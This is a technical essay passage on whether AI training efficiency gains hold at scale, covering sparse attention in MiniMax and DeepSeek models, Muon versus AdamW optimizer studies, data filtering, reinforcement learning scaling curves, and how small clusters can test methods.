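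Most pre-training uses fairly short sequences. MiniMax trained its M2 model on 19.9 trillion of its 29.2 trillion tokens before it began extending the maximum sequence length beyond 8,000 tokens, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*. At that length, sparse attention would cut the arithmetic by around a sixth. The large savings come later, when a model processes long documents, trains on long reinforcement learning tasks or serves users. These savings are also smaller in practice than in theory. On an H800, Lai and colleagues measured speedups of 14.2x for processing a million-token text and 7.6x for generating new tokens after it.

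### MiniMax's return to full attention

Reducing arithmetic makes a model more efficient only if the model stays as good, and MiniMax's experience shows how hard this is to check on small models. MiniMax-Text-01 and MiniMax-M1 combined linear-attention layers with full-attention layers. M1 has 456 billion parameters, 45.9 billion of them active, and can process up to a million tokens. The company returned to full attention in every layer for its next model, M2, released in late 2025.

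Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, wrote in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the team chose full attention because earlier tests had been misleading. Small models with the mixed design had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, including MMLU and a mathematics test. At a larger scale, the mixed design was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several pieces of information to reach an answer. The team then built small tests for this weakness and improved the design until it seemed to match full attention again. But Sun says they didn't know whether those tests would still predict performance in even larger models, or whether other weaknesses remained.

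This result suggests that the gain from linear attention shrinks with scale. MiniMax gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the loss was or how quickly it grew. The small models may also have had the same weakness without it showing up in tests, because small models do badly at multi-hop reasoning with any kind of attention. In either case, small experiments would have led a chip-poor lab to adopt a design that performed worse than expected in the full-size model.

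When MiniMax tried to use sliding windows in M2, it took models already trained with full attention, replaced part of that attention with windows, and trained them further on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens.

| Test before fine-tuning | Full attention | Partly windowed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding the most common words in 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
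| The same in 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
| Translating from English into a language learned from the supplied text | 44.8 | 27.2 |

The usual short benchmarks showed no difference. Performance was worse on longer texts, and this carried over to some practical tasks after fine-tuning. The score fell from 54.7 to 50.2 on a test of fixing real software, and from 32.5 to 21.0 on a simulated telecoms help desk, but rose from 62.3 to 67.5 on the retail version of the help desk test.

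All of these comparisons used models of one size, so they show that the loss grows with text length, but not whether it grows with training compute. The conversion may also have caused part of the loss. Sun found that many of the attention patterns a model uses to retrieve information form early in pre-training, and that later training can hardly change them. A model trained with windows from the start might have learned to work around the windows' limits.

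### Sparse attention in DeepSeek's models and in M4

DeepSeek instead has the model learn which earlier tokens to select. In its first design, Native Sparse Attention, each token attends to a compressed view of the whole text, a few selected blocks in full detail, and a window of recent tokens. Its later design, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, builds on latent attention and uses a lightweight index to pick individual tokens, as Lai and colleagues describe.

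DeepSeek published tests of both designs. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model from scratch with the first and reported that the model matched or beat a full-attention version on most benchmarks. It converted its V3.1 model to the second through further training and reported broadly similar results to the original on short and long texts. These tests suggest that learned selection loses little quality up to the size of DeepSeek's main models, but each compares sparse and full attention at only one size, so they don't show how the comparison changes with scale.

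Lai and colleagues at MiniMax trained two versions of a mixture of experts with 109 billion parameters from scratch on 3 trillion tokens each, one with full attention and one with their sparse attention. At about $10^{23}$ FLOP, this comparison is far larger than any of the published mixture-of-experts experiments described above. The two loss curves were almost identical throughout training. The sparse model scored 67.2 on MMLU, against 67.0 for the full-attention model, and 77.5 against 75.0 on a retrieval test with 32,000 tokens. It did slightly worse on BBH, with 66.6 against 67.7.

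Lai and colleagues also converted a full-attention model to sparse attention late in its training. After extra training on long texts, it scored 72.1 on the 128,000-token version of the retrieval test, against 72.0 for full attention. Conversion alone therefore can't explain why the sliding windows failed. A sliding window excludes all text outside it, while sparse attention uses an index to select any earlier block that looks useful. The converted model still lost about two points on a task that involves ranking and using long documents, and Lai and colleagues list the remaining gap in long-text retrieval as an unsolved problem.

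MiniMax then adopted the method in its main models. According to MiniMax, M3, released in June 2026, needs a twentieth of its predecessor's compute per token at a million tokens of text. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reports that M4 followed in early December, with 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active. All 68 of its attention layers use a revised form of sparse attention. MiniMax gives limited chip memory as a main reason for the design, and says the new version needs a quarter as much memory for each earlier token as the previous one.

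*China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, credited the redesign of M4 with a 55-fold rise in overall efficiency within two months. That figure covers the whole system, including the use of solid-state drives to hold data that would otherwise fill the chips' memory, so it isn't a compute-equivalent gain. Much of the gain would have no value to a lab whose chips had enough memory, but the savings in attention arithmetic would carry over to any chip. Those savings should matter more as reinforcement learning grows, because its long tasks fill the model's context. M4's reinforcement learning used 20% as much compute as its pre-training.

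*Flash-MSA* (Nanduru, 2026) lists models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Meituan and MiniMax that use sparse attention. Adoption by four developers suggests that the method works in large models, but a developer might accept a small loss of quality to process long texts with much less compute.

To find out whether that loss grows, a lab would have to train models with full, sparse and linear attention from scratch at several sizes, on the same text, and put them through the same reinforcement learning. It would then test each model at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens, on tasks that require combining facts from distant parts of the text. Prediction loss alone would be a poor guide, because most tokens are easy to predict from nearby text. If the gap between full and sparse attention stayed the same from size to size, small experiments would be enough to choose between them. The experiment would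 be expensive for the labs that most need the result. Sun says that the compute needed for a statistically clear result rises steeply as the tasks get harder.

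## Do gains from optimizers, data filtering and reinforcement learning hold at scale?

Mixture of experts and sparse attention change the network. Labs also save compute by changing the optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters), the choice of training text and the recipe for reinforcement learning. All three involve hyperparameters, settings that developers choose before a run, and the best values often change as models grow. If a team reuses a small model's settings on a large one, it may lose some of a gain that better settings would have preserved.

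### How AdamW and Muon update a model

The optimizer turns the corrections from each training step into actual changes to the parameters. AdamW, long the standard optimizer for language models, treats each parameter separately:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda w$$

Here $m$ is a running average of the parameter's recent corrections, $v$ is a running average of their squares, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ makes all parameters move at a similar pace. The last term, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

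Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. Suppose the averaged corrections to a two-by-two matrix are

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix} = 4.5\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + 0.5\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The pattern on the left is nine times as strong as the one on the right. If the corrections have been steady, AdamW scales all four numbers to about 1, which keeps the strong pattern and loses the weak one. Muon gives both patterns the same strength, so the model also learns from the weak one. The resulting update has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For larger matrices, Muon approximates this result with a series of matrix multiplications. AdamW still handles the parameters that Muon doesn't suit, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers.

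The Chinese lab Moonshot reported that the Muon optimizer needed about half as much compute as AdamW in models from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters, according to *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). *Muon* (2025) gives nearly the same figure, 48 to 52%, with the saving improving slightly as models get larger. Moonshot later trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon. DeepSeek-V4 and Zhipu's GLM-5 also used Muon, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

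### Two measurements of Muon's gain

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) argues that many claims of a twofold speedup come from comparing a new optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW. It reports that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW itself about twice as fast for a 100-million-parameter model.

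They then compared AdamW with ten other optimizers. On six combinations of model size and amount of training text, they adjusted one hyperparameter at a time until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. On six more, they tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had differed among the first six. For models of 1.2 billion parameters, where full tuning would have taken too much compute, they predicted the best hyperparameters from a formula fitted to the smaller models. They measured each optimizer's gain as how many times more text AdamW needed to reach the same loss, which for a fixed model size is also the ratio of compute. Muon's gain was at most 1.4x in the smallest models and fell to about 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters. They predicted from scaling laws that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

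Qiu and colleagues replied in December 2025 that the gain stays near 1.4x. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly on a model with 190 million parameters and used rules to adjust the settings for larger models. The learning-rate rule comes from theory and is meant to keep changes in each layer's output the same size as the network gets wider. The weight-decay rule makes the decay inversely proportional to width. The gain disappeared quickly when they left the small model's settings unchanged, and it fell below 1.1x at 1.4 billion parameters when they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works for AdamW.

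| | Wen and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes, in parameters | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 190 million to 1.4 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 20 to 160 | 20 |
| Tokens per training step | at least 400,000 | about 120,000 |
| Muon's weight decay | the same at every size | weaker in wider models |
| Muon's gain in the largest models | about 1.1x | about 1.4x |

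The largest models in the two studies are nearly the same size, so the results do conflict. But the difference in loss is small. Qiu and colleagues note that when loss falls as slowly as $C^{-0.05}$, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute. By the same reasoning, the difference between 1.1x and 1.4x is a little over 1% of the loss, which a poor choice of weight decay could easily hide. Wen and colleagues checked their formula with a full round of tuning at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW. If the formula predicted worse settings for Muon than for AdamW, their comparison understated Muon's gain.

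Their later paper, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), supports that explanation and links the shrinking gain to constant weight decay. It replaces weight decay with Hyperball, a method that fixes the overall size of each parameter matrix and of each update. At 1.2 billion parameters, this raised Muon's gain over AdamW from about 10% to between 20 and 30%, and the gain grew in longer runs. The team also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 159 billion tokens, about 20 per parameter, and its loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's. The earlier scaling laws had predicted that ordinary Muon would fall behind AdamW by that size. The team chose the settings for both 8-billion-parameter runs by hand, so the 0.04 difference is not a precise measure of the gain.

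Most of the apparent decline therefore seems to have come from tuning. A gain of 1.2x to 1.4x is a reasonable estimate for models of around a billion parameters, and Moonshot's 2x looks too high for a comparison with a well-tuned AdamW.

These gains all exclude Muon's own arithmetic. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every comparison on equal amounts of data, but AdamW won on small language models given equal training time, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the run. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for image generators with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon kept its lead per step at every size, but AdamW reached intermediate levels of loss in less time. Small experiments can exaggerate this overhead, because Muon's update takes the same amount of arithmetic however much text a step contains, and large runs process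 far more text per step. Wen and colleagues cite work that brought the overhead below 10%. Muon also needs whole matrices, which the usual software for large clusters splits among many chips, so it adds traffic between chips unless engineers reorganise the work.

### Larger runs and fine-tuning

The largest run by Qiu and colleagues used roughly $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) tested Muon at about $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP on two mixture-of-experts models that combine attention with layers that keep a running summary of the text. One model has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other has 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens.

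| Average score | 30B, AdamW | 30B, Muon | 72B, AdamW | 72B, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per training step | 25 million | 25 million | 25 million | 50 million |
| Coding | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common sense | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

Muon reached a lower training loss in both models, so it still had an advantage at this scale. Khona and colleagues don't convert the difference in loss into compute, and the benchmark scores are too uneven to show whether the gain is nearer 1.1x or 1.4x. They matched the size of Muon's updates to AdamW's and used the same weight decay for both, rather than tuning each optimizer separately. If Qiu and colleagues are right, that would put Muon at a disadvantage in the larger model.

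The other result, that Muon and a related optimizer, SOAP, still worked well with 100 million tokens per step, matters more to a lab with a new cluster. A large cluster needs more text per step to keep its chips busy, but AdamW trains less efficiently when steps become very large. A 25-million-token step spread over 100,000 chips gives each chip only 250 tokens, while a 100-million-token step gives each chip 1,000. A lab with 2,000 chips has 12,500 tokens per chip even with the smaller step, so it benefits little from this advantage until it has a larger cluster.

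A lower pre-training loss may not lead to a better finished model. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of 30 to 600 million parameters with Muon or AdamW, in nearly 600 runs, and then fine-tuned them on mathematics, instructions or music. Muon had the lower pre-training loss at every data budget. After fine-tuning, Muon also gave the better balance between learning the new material and retaining the old when the models had seen little pre-training text, but AdamW did when they had seen a lot.

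The larger the model, the fewer training tokens per parameter it took for AdamW to become the better optimizer. On one mathematics dataset, the threshold was 320 tokens per parameter for the 30-million-parameter model and 10 for the 600-million-parameter one. DeepSeek-V3 trained on about 400 tokens per active parameter, which is above both thresholds.

Li and colleagues explain the reversal by how far a model's score for the right next token lies above the average score of the wrong tokens, divided by the spread of the wrong scores. When this ratio is high, fine-tuning is less likely to push a wrong token into first place. Models trained with Muon had the higher ratio after training on a little text, while those trained with AdamW had the higher ratio after training on a lot. Using plain gradient descent as a stand-in for AdamW in a simplified model of memory, they prove that its ratio after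 one update rises relative to Muon's as the number of facts grows.

Bad tuning is a less likely explanation here, because the reversal also appeared when the team chose pre-training settings for the best result after fine-tuning. But the models were small and dense, and the team doesn't expect the reversal when the fine-tuning data closely resembles the pre-training data. Kimi K2 went through extensive post-training, and no public version trained with AdamW exists for comparison. If the reversal holds in large models, a compute-equivalent gain based on pre-training loss would overstate Muon's value to a lab that sells fine-tuned models.

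### When filtered text runs out

Developers usually discard most of the web text they collect, because a short training run produces a better model on clean text than on raw text. Better data also gave a larger gain than better recipes in Patel and Han's small models. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) find in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that the advantage of clean text over raw text shrinks with compute and eventually reverses.

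Researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five filters to it. The loosest kept about half of the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. They then trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as needed. With little compute, the raw text gave the worst results. With enough compute, models of at least 330 million parameters did better on raw text than on any filtered version. For most of the filters, a model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of doing better on raw text.

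Repetition is part of the reason. The strictest filter leaves about 14 million tokens, so a run of 10 billion tokens repeats them about 700 times, compared with 15 times for the raw text. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had already described this effect in models trained on images and captions, where a popular filter kept about a tenth of the data and lost its advantage as the examples repeated.

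Large models also tolerate low-quality text better than small ones. Mohri and colleagues added new documents with the words in random order, using twice as much shuffled text as original text. This made a 15-million-parameter model worse but improved a 330-million-parameter model in a long training run. Shuffled documents still show which words tend to occur together, and a model with enough capacity can apparently use that information while keeping it separate from normal writing. They also prove that, in a simple linear model, unrelated tasks don't interfere with one another once the model has enough capacity to represent them all.

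The more text there is to start with, the longer a model must train before raw text beats filtered text. With a billion-parameter model, raw text beat RefinedWeb, a filter that keeps 13% of the text, after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through a 2-billion-token sample and ten through a 10-billion-token one. Extending this trend to the 240 trillion tokens in their copy of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw text would overtake filtered text at about $10^{30}$ FLOP. This is a long extrapolation from samples at most 1/24,000 of that size, and it covers only dense models without synthetic data. But $10^{30}$ FLOP is about 300,000 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3 and 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pre-training runs, so filtering would still be useful on the next generation of clusters even if the estimate were far off.

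The best filter changes much sooner. The strictest of the five, applied to the whole archive, yields about 3.8 trillion tokens. A training run as long as DeepSeek-V3's, which used 14.8 trillion tokens, would go through that text about four times, roughly when earlier work found that repeated text starts to lose value. With 50 times the compute, Chinchilla's rule calls for about seven times as much text, or 105 trillion tokens. That would mean 28 passes through the strictly filtered text, but only three or four through text filtered like RefinedWeb. A lab that kept its small-run filter would lose much of the gain, but could keep more of it by loosening the filter.

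### Speed and ceilings in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, developers usually track the share of problems that a model solves, which can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve instead of the usual scaling law:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

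$R_0$ is the pass rate near the start and $A$ is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total improvement, and $B$ sets how steeply it improves. The team spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems, and tested it on 1,000 problems left out of its training.

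| Change to the recipe | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Generating new answers while the model is still learning from old ones | faster learning |
| Different ways of averaging the loss and rescaling rewards | mostly faster or slower learning |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A newer loss function in place of the widely used DAPO | higher ceiling |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | slower at first, higher ceiling |
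| More problems per training step | slower at first, higher ceiling |

A lab with little compute could easily choose the wrong recipe, because small batches and short answers look better in short runs. A component's effect also depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed components one at a time from their final recipe, ScaleRL, most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they reached it. More precise arithmetic had raised the ceiling a lot in the earlier recipe, but in ScaleRL it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it did help a larger mixture-of-experts model.

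The distinction between speed and ceiling matters when compute grows. Suppose two recipes start at a pass rate of 0.20 and have the same $C_{\text{mid}}$ and a $B$ of 2, but the old one has a ceiling of 0.52 and the new one 0.61. The starting rate is illustrative, and the ceilings are those measured with and without the more precise arithmetic. Solving the equation for compute gives the new recipe's compute-equivalent gain:

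| Compute spent on the new recipe | Pass rate | Gain over the old recipe |
|---|---|---|
| $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 0.405 | 1.3x |
| $1.5\,C_{\text{mid}}$ | 0.484 | 1.9x |
| $1.8\,C_{\text{mid}}$ | 0.513 | 3.8x |
| $2\,C_{\text{mid}}$ | 0.528 | no amount of compute is enough |

A change that only doubles the speed of learning gives a constant 2x gain, but that gain becomes less useful as compute grows. With the new recipe's ceiling, the change raises the pass rate by 12 percentage points at $C_{\text{mid}}$ and by less than a tenth of a point at 20 times that budget. The lab would need a larger model, harder problems or a better recipe to benefit from the rest of its compute.

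Two of the changes that raised the ceiling, the more precise arithmetic and one of the newer loss functions, came from MiniMax. Khatri and colleagues used both in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200, a chip more advanced than any MiniMax could legally import. This supports the view that a chip-poor lab's methods can carry over to better hardware.

The curves don't yet support long extrapolations. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 hours of their largest run and correctly predicted the next 50,000, a doubling of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports reliable predictions up to twice the compute in mathematics, with more variation in coding and planning. According to the paper, the ceiling becomes visible only late in training, beyond what most labs with limited compute can reach. Before then, a line that rises steadily with the logarithm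 of compute fits about as well as a curve with a ceiling, so these labs may not be able to tell which of their changes affect the ceiling.

Model size also affects how much reinforcement learning helps. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 47% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, while distillation from the much larger R1 brought it to 72.6%. DeepSeek concluded that small models might need enormous compute to learn as much by reinforcement learning alone. Khatri and colleagues later found that a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters passed an 8-billion-parameter model's best performance using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. But they also showed that the best performance a model can reach depends on the training recipe, so a better recipe might have narrowed the gap in DeepSeek's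 test. Forethought adds that a model must solve some problems by itself before rewards can teach it anything, which very small models may fail to do. It considers the evidence for scale-dependence suggestive, since nobody has measured how the compute-equivalent gain of reinforcement learning changes with scale.

### Telling a method's limits from poor tuning

*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) shows that tuning can change both the size of a measured gain and whether it grows or shrinks with scale. The paper compares ordinary Muon with a version that scales its weight decay. The new version appeared to save 1.52x in compute when both used the same settings, but only 1.03x when each was tuned separately. As model size increased eightfold, the advantage with shared settings shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. With separate tuning, it grew from 0.0036 to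 0.0051.

Tuning both methods separately at each size is therefore the best test. When that takes too much compute, a team can double and halve the main settings in its largest model, as Qiu and colleagues did. If either change lowers the new method's loss, poor tuning explains at least part of the shrinking gain. If neither does, the method itself is a more likely cause, though other settings might still be wrong. For data filters, the equivalent test is to add fresh text of the same quality. If the gain returns, the filter was still useful but had left too little text.

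Even a correct diagnosis may not help a lab with a new cluster, because tuning its largest run is usually too expensive. Xin fitted a rule for the best settings to the two smallest models, and its predictions for the third were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high. The error worsened results by up to 0.002 bits per byte, a large part of the new version's advantage. This risk is greater for methods that are more sensitive to their settings. In the comparison of Muon and AdamW on equal data and equal time, a single randomly chosen setting fell short of the best available one by an average of 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. A lab moving from 2,000 chips to 100,000 could lose Muon's entire gain through badly chosen settings, even if Muon works equally well at both scales.

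## Can small clusters find the methods that work on large ones?

A lab with few chips can adopt any published method and only has to check that it works. Finding new methods is harder, because the lab has to judge from small experiments which ideas will still help in a much larger run. A lab that can't do this depends on what richer labs choose to publish.

### What 36 methods cost to develop

Small experiments have produced many of the methods in today's large models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. For each method, it estimates the total compute and the hardware speed used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it. Developing about half of the methods took no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half took no more hardware than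 eight H100s. All the experiments in the 2017 transformer paper used roughly $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, which 2,000 H800s running at 40% of their rated speed would finish in under a minute.

Nine of the 36 methods needed a negligible number of operations. Many of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so a few training steps are enough to test them, but those steps may need a lot of chips. For example, ZeRO, which spreads a model's training state over many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. Most such methods lower the cost per operation without changing the learning curve, so they add little to the compute-equivalent gain.

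Barnett concludes that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states probably have enough hardware. Five of the 17 methods catalogued for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself. Barnett mentions this share as a source of bias, since developers tend to cite their own work, but it also shows that a lab under export controls can develop methods good enough for its largest model.

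The count leaves out failed experiments and any later work that showed a method still helped in bigger models. Including the failures alone wouldn't change the conclusion much. If the transformer had been the one success among 20 attempts that each used the same amount of compute, those H800s could still have run all 20 in about 17 minutes. Testing methods at scale takes far more compute. The catalogue also excludes post-training and anything closed labs have kept secret.

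Developing new methods is also taking more compute. Among methods that needed real training runs, the compute used to develop each new one grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median method will take $10^{24}$ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. A lab with 2,000 H800s could do those experiments in about 15 days. With 2,000 H20s, it would have less than a third of the projected hardware, and the experiments would take more than three months. Some of the growth may only reflect researchers using the chips they have, and Barnett expects that scarcity would push them towards smaller experiments and kinds of method that take less compute to develop.

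### Promising ideas that fail in large models

Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI adds that training a model to reason would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, even if someone had thought of it then. Researchers needed a much stronger model to find out that the idea worked, even though the idea itself needed little compute.

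Gundlach and colleagues make the related point that a gain that grows with compute may look modest in a small run. A method could even do harm in a small run and still be worth using at scale.

Their two examples support this unequally. Even in tiny models, the transformer needed several times less compute than an LSTM, so anyone comparing the two would have noticed its advantage. Chinchilla's rule gained so little between $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOP that a lab limited to runs of that size would have had no reason to prefer it.

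Josephson gives multi-query attention as another example. Its inventor tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, and its value became clear only when models outgrew their chips' memory. He therefore expects export controls to slow the discovery and validation of the biggest advances, the opposite of Barnett's conclusion. But multi-query attention, like the transformer, came out of small experiments. Barnett measured the compute needed to invent and test a method, while Josephson is mostly concerned with the compute needed to recognise that it matters.

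Rich labs use big test runs to identify the methods that work on large clusters. In a conversation about GPT-4.5, excerpted on the annotated page *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff recalled "a number of very large de-risking runs" for a model meant to be a tenfold increase in scale over GPT-4. A chip-poor lab that expects a 50-fold increase can't do comparable runs until the chips arrive.

### Choosing the best of 20 ideas

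Some ideas disappoint at scale because they were never as good as they looked in small runs. Suppose a lab tries 20 ideas, each in one small run, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Even two runs of the same method end with slightly different losses, because they start from different random parameters and process the text in a different order. If the standard deviation of this difference is 0.5% of the loss, the noise in each measured gain is equivalent to about 10% of the compute, since Qiu and colleagues count 2% of the loss as worth 40% of the compute.

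The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the true gains have a spread of $\tau$ around zero and the noise is $\sigma$, the winner's apparent gain and its average gain on a retest are

$$1.87\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.87\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\times\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

With noise of 10%, this gives:

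| Spread of the true gains | Winner's apparent gain | Average gain on retest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no idea does anything) | 19% | 0 |
| 5% | 21% | 4% |
| 10% | 26% | 13% |
| 20% | 42% | 33% |

The figures are illustrative, but the first two rows should worry a lab looking for small improvements, because the best of 20 worthless ideas looks almost as good as the best of 20 ideas with real but small effects. The OpenAI conversation describes progress in data efficiency as "10% here, 20% there", which is about the size of the false gains in the table.

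Running every idea four times halves the noise. In the 5% case, this raises the winner's real gain from about 4% to nearly 7%, but it takes four times the compute. Rerunning only the best few ideas and judging them by the new runs alone takes less. Neither remedy shows how an idea will perform in a larger model. In the 5% case, the chosen idea is harmful about 18% of the time. If each idea's gain also shifts at random by about 10 percentage points between the small and the large model, that share rises to about 35%. A lab with a big cluster can catch the mistake in an intermediate run, but a lab with few chips may carry it into its main run.

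Rerunning also won't remove errors caused by the test's design. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 ways of preparing training text. Teams usually make such comparisons by training one small model on each version with identical settings. But a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of the same dataset, one with more duplicates removed, because each did best at a different rate. The ranking from a 125-million-parameter model at a standard learning rate also differed greatly from the ranking from carefully tuned billion-parameter models.

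Their remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. After one step at learning rate $\eta$, the loss on the test text changes by approximately

$$-\eta\, g_{\text{test}}\cdot g_{\text{train}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_{\text{train}}^{\top} H g_{\text{train}}$$

where each $g$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest on that text, and $H$ describes how the test loss curves. The first term measures how far learning from the training text also helps on the test text. At ordinary learning rates the second term can outweigh differences in the first, and a tiny $\eta$ makes it negligible. With this change the rank correlation between small and large models rose above 0.95. That is an inexpensive improvement for any lab, though Wang and colleagues tested it only up to a billion parameters.

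### Runs at rising sizes

A lab that has fitted scaling laws to the old and new methods can extend both curves to its target size. It should also train at least one model larger than those used in the fit to check the prediction.

Small training runs can predict the results of much larger ones. DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of its first 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the compute, a case cited in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026). Ant Group built a standard set of small runs, which it calls a wind tunnel, for its Ling 2.0 models. According to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the company's report on those models, the wind tunnel tests a new idea with about 1% of the compute of a full run and gives reliable predictions at more than 100 times the scale of the tests. Ant Group used these methods to design Ling-1T, which has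 a trillion parameters. Still, no one can tell from one finished model whether a design that the small runs rejected would have done better.

The 1% figure allows a rough estimate of what a small cluster can do. Ling-1T has 51 billion active parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens, which implies about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. On 2,000 H800s at 40% of rated speed, the full run would take about three months, and a test using 1% of the compute would take about 21 hours. A lab with a cluster that size can therefore comfortably screen ideas for its own largest model.

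For a three-month run on 100,000 equally fast chips, a 1% test would need 50 times as much compute. It would occupy the old cluster for about 45 days, so the lab could test eight ideas a year if it did nothing else. Once the new chips arrive, each test takes 21 hours again. Until then, the lab can search for methods that suit the large cluster, but only very slowly unless it runs smaller tests and extrapolates further.

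In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found usable scaling laws in models with as few as 4 million parameters, far below the roughly 100 million that earlier researchers had considered the minimum. This required thorough tuning. Trying four or 16 random combinations of settings at each model size produced no reliable curve. With 64 combinations the curve was visible but imprecise, and an accurate curve required 256.

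Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. Only 7.9% of random combinations of settings brought the 4-million-parameter model within 0.1 bits per character of its best loss, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of including a good combination for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. But each small run takes little compute. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

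Lourie and colleagues used this approach to test whether normalisation works better before or after each block of a transformer, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to answer. They trained about 1,500 models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using roughly as much compute as training five models of one billion parameters each. Normalising first was easier to tune and scaled better over the range they tested, which agrees with modern practice.

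The extrapolated curves were much less clear. When the fit gave each design its own loss floor, normalising afterwards appeared to win eventually, at sizes larger than those tested. When both designs shared a floor, normalising first stayed ahead. Far beyond the data, comparing two scaling laws amounts to comparing their floors, which small runs hardly constrain. Estimates of the floor differed widely between separate samples of 128 runs per size. Lourie and colleagues therefore rely on the curves near the data and on other evidence, such as how hard each design is to tune. They also knew the accepted answer beforehand, whereas a lab testing a new idea would not.

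*Skaling* (2026) reduces the compute needed to fit the curves by adding an exponent to DeepMind's formula that links the term for model size with the term for text. A team can then fit the formula with small models trained on a lot of text and larger models trained on a little, and skip the runs that are large in both respects. The predictions match those from a full set of runs but take up to ten times less compute. This would help a lab with few chips, but the lab would still depend on the formula holding for the runs it skipped.

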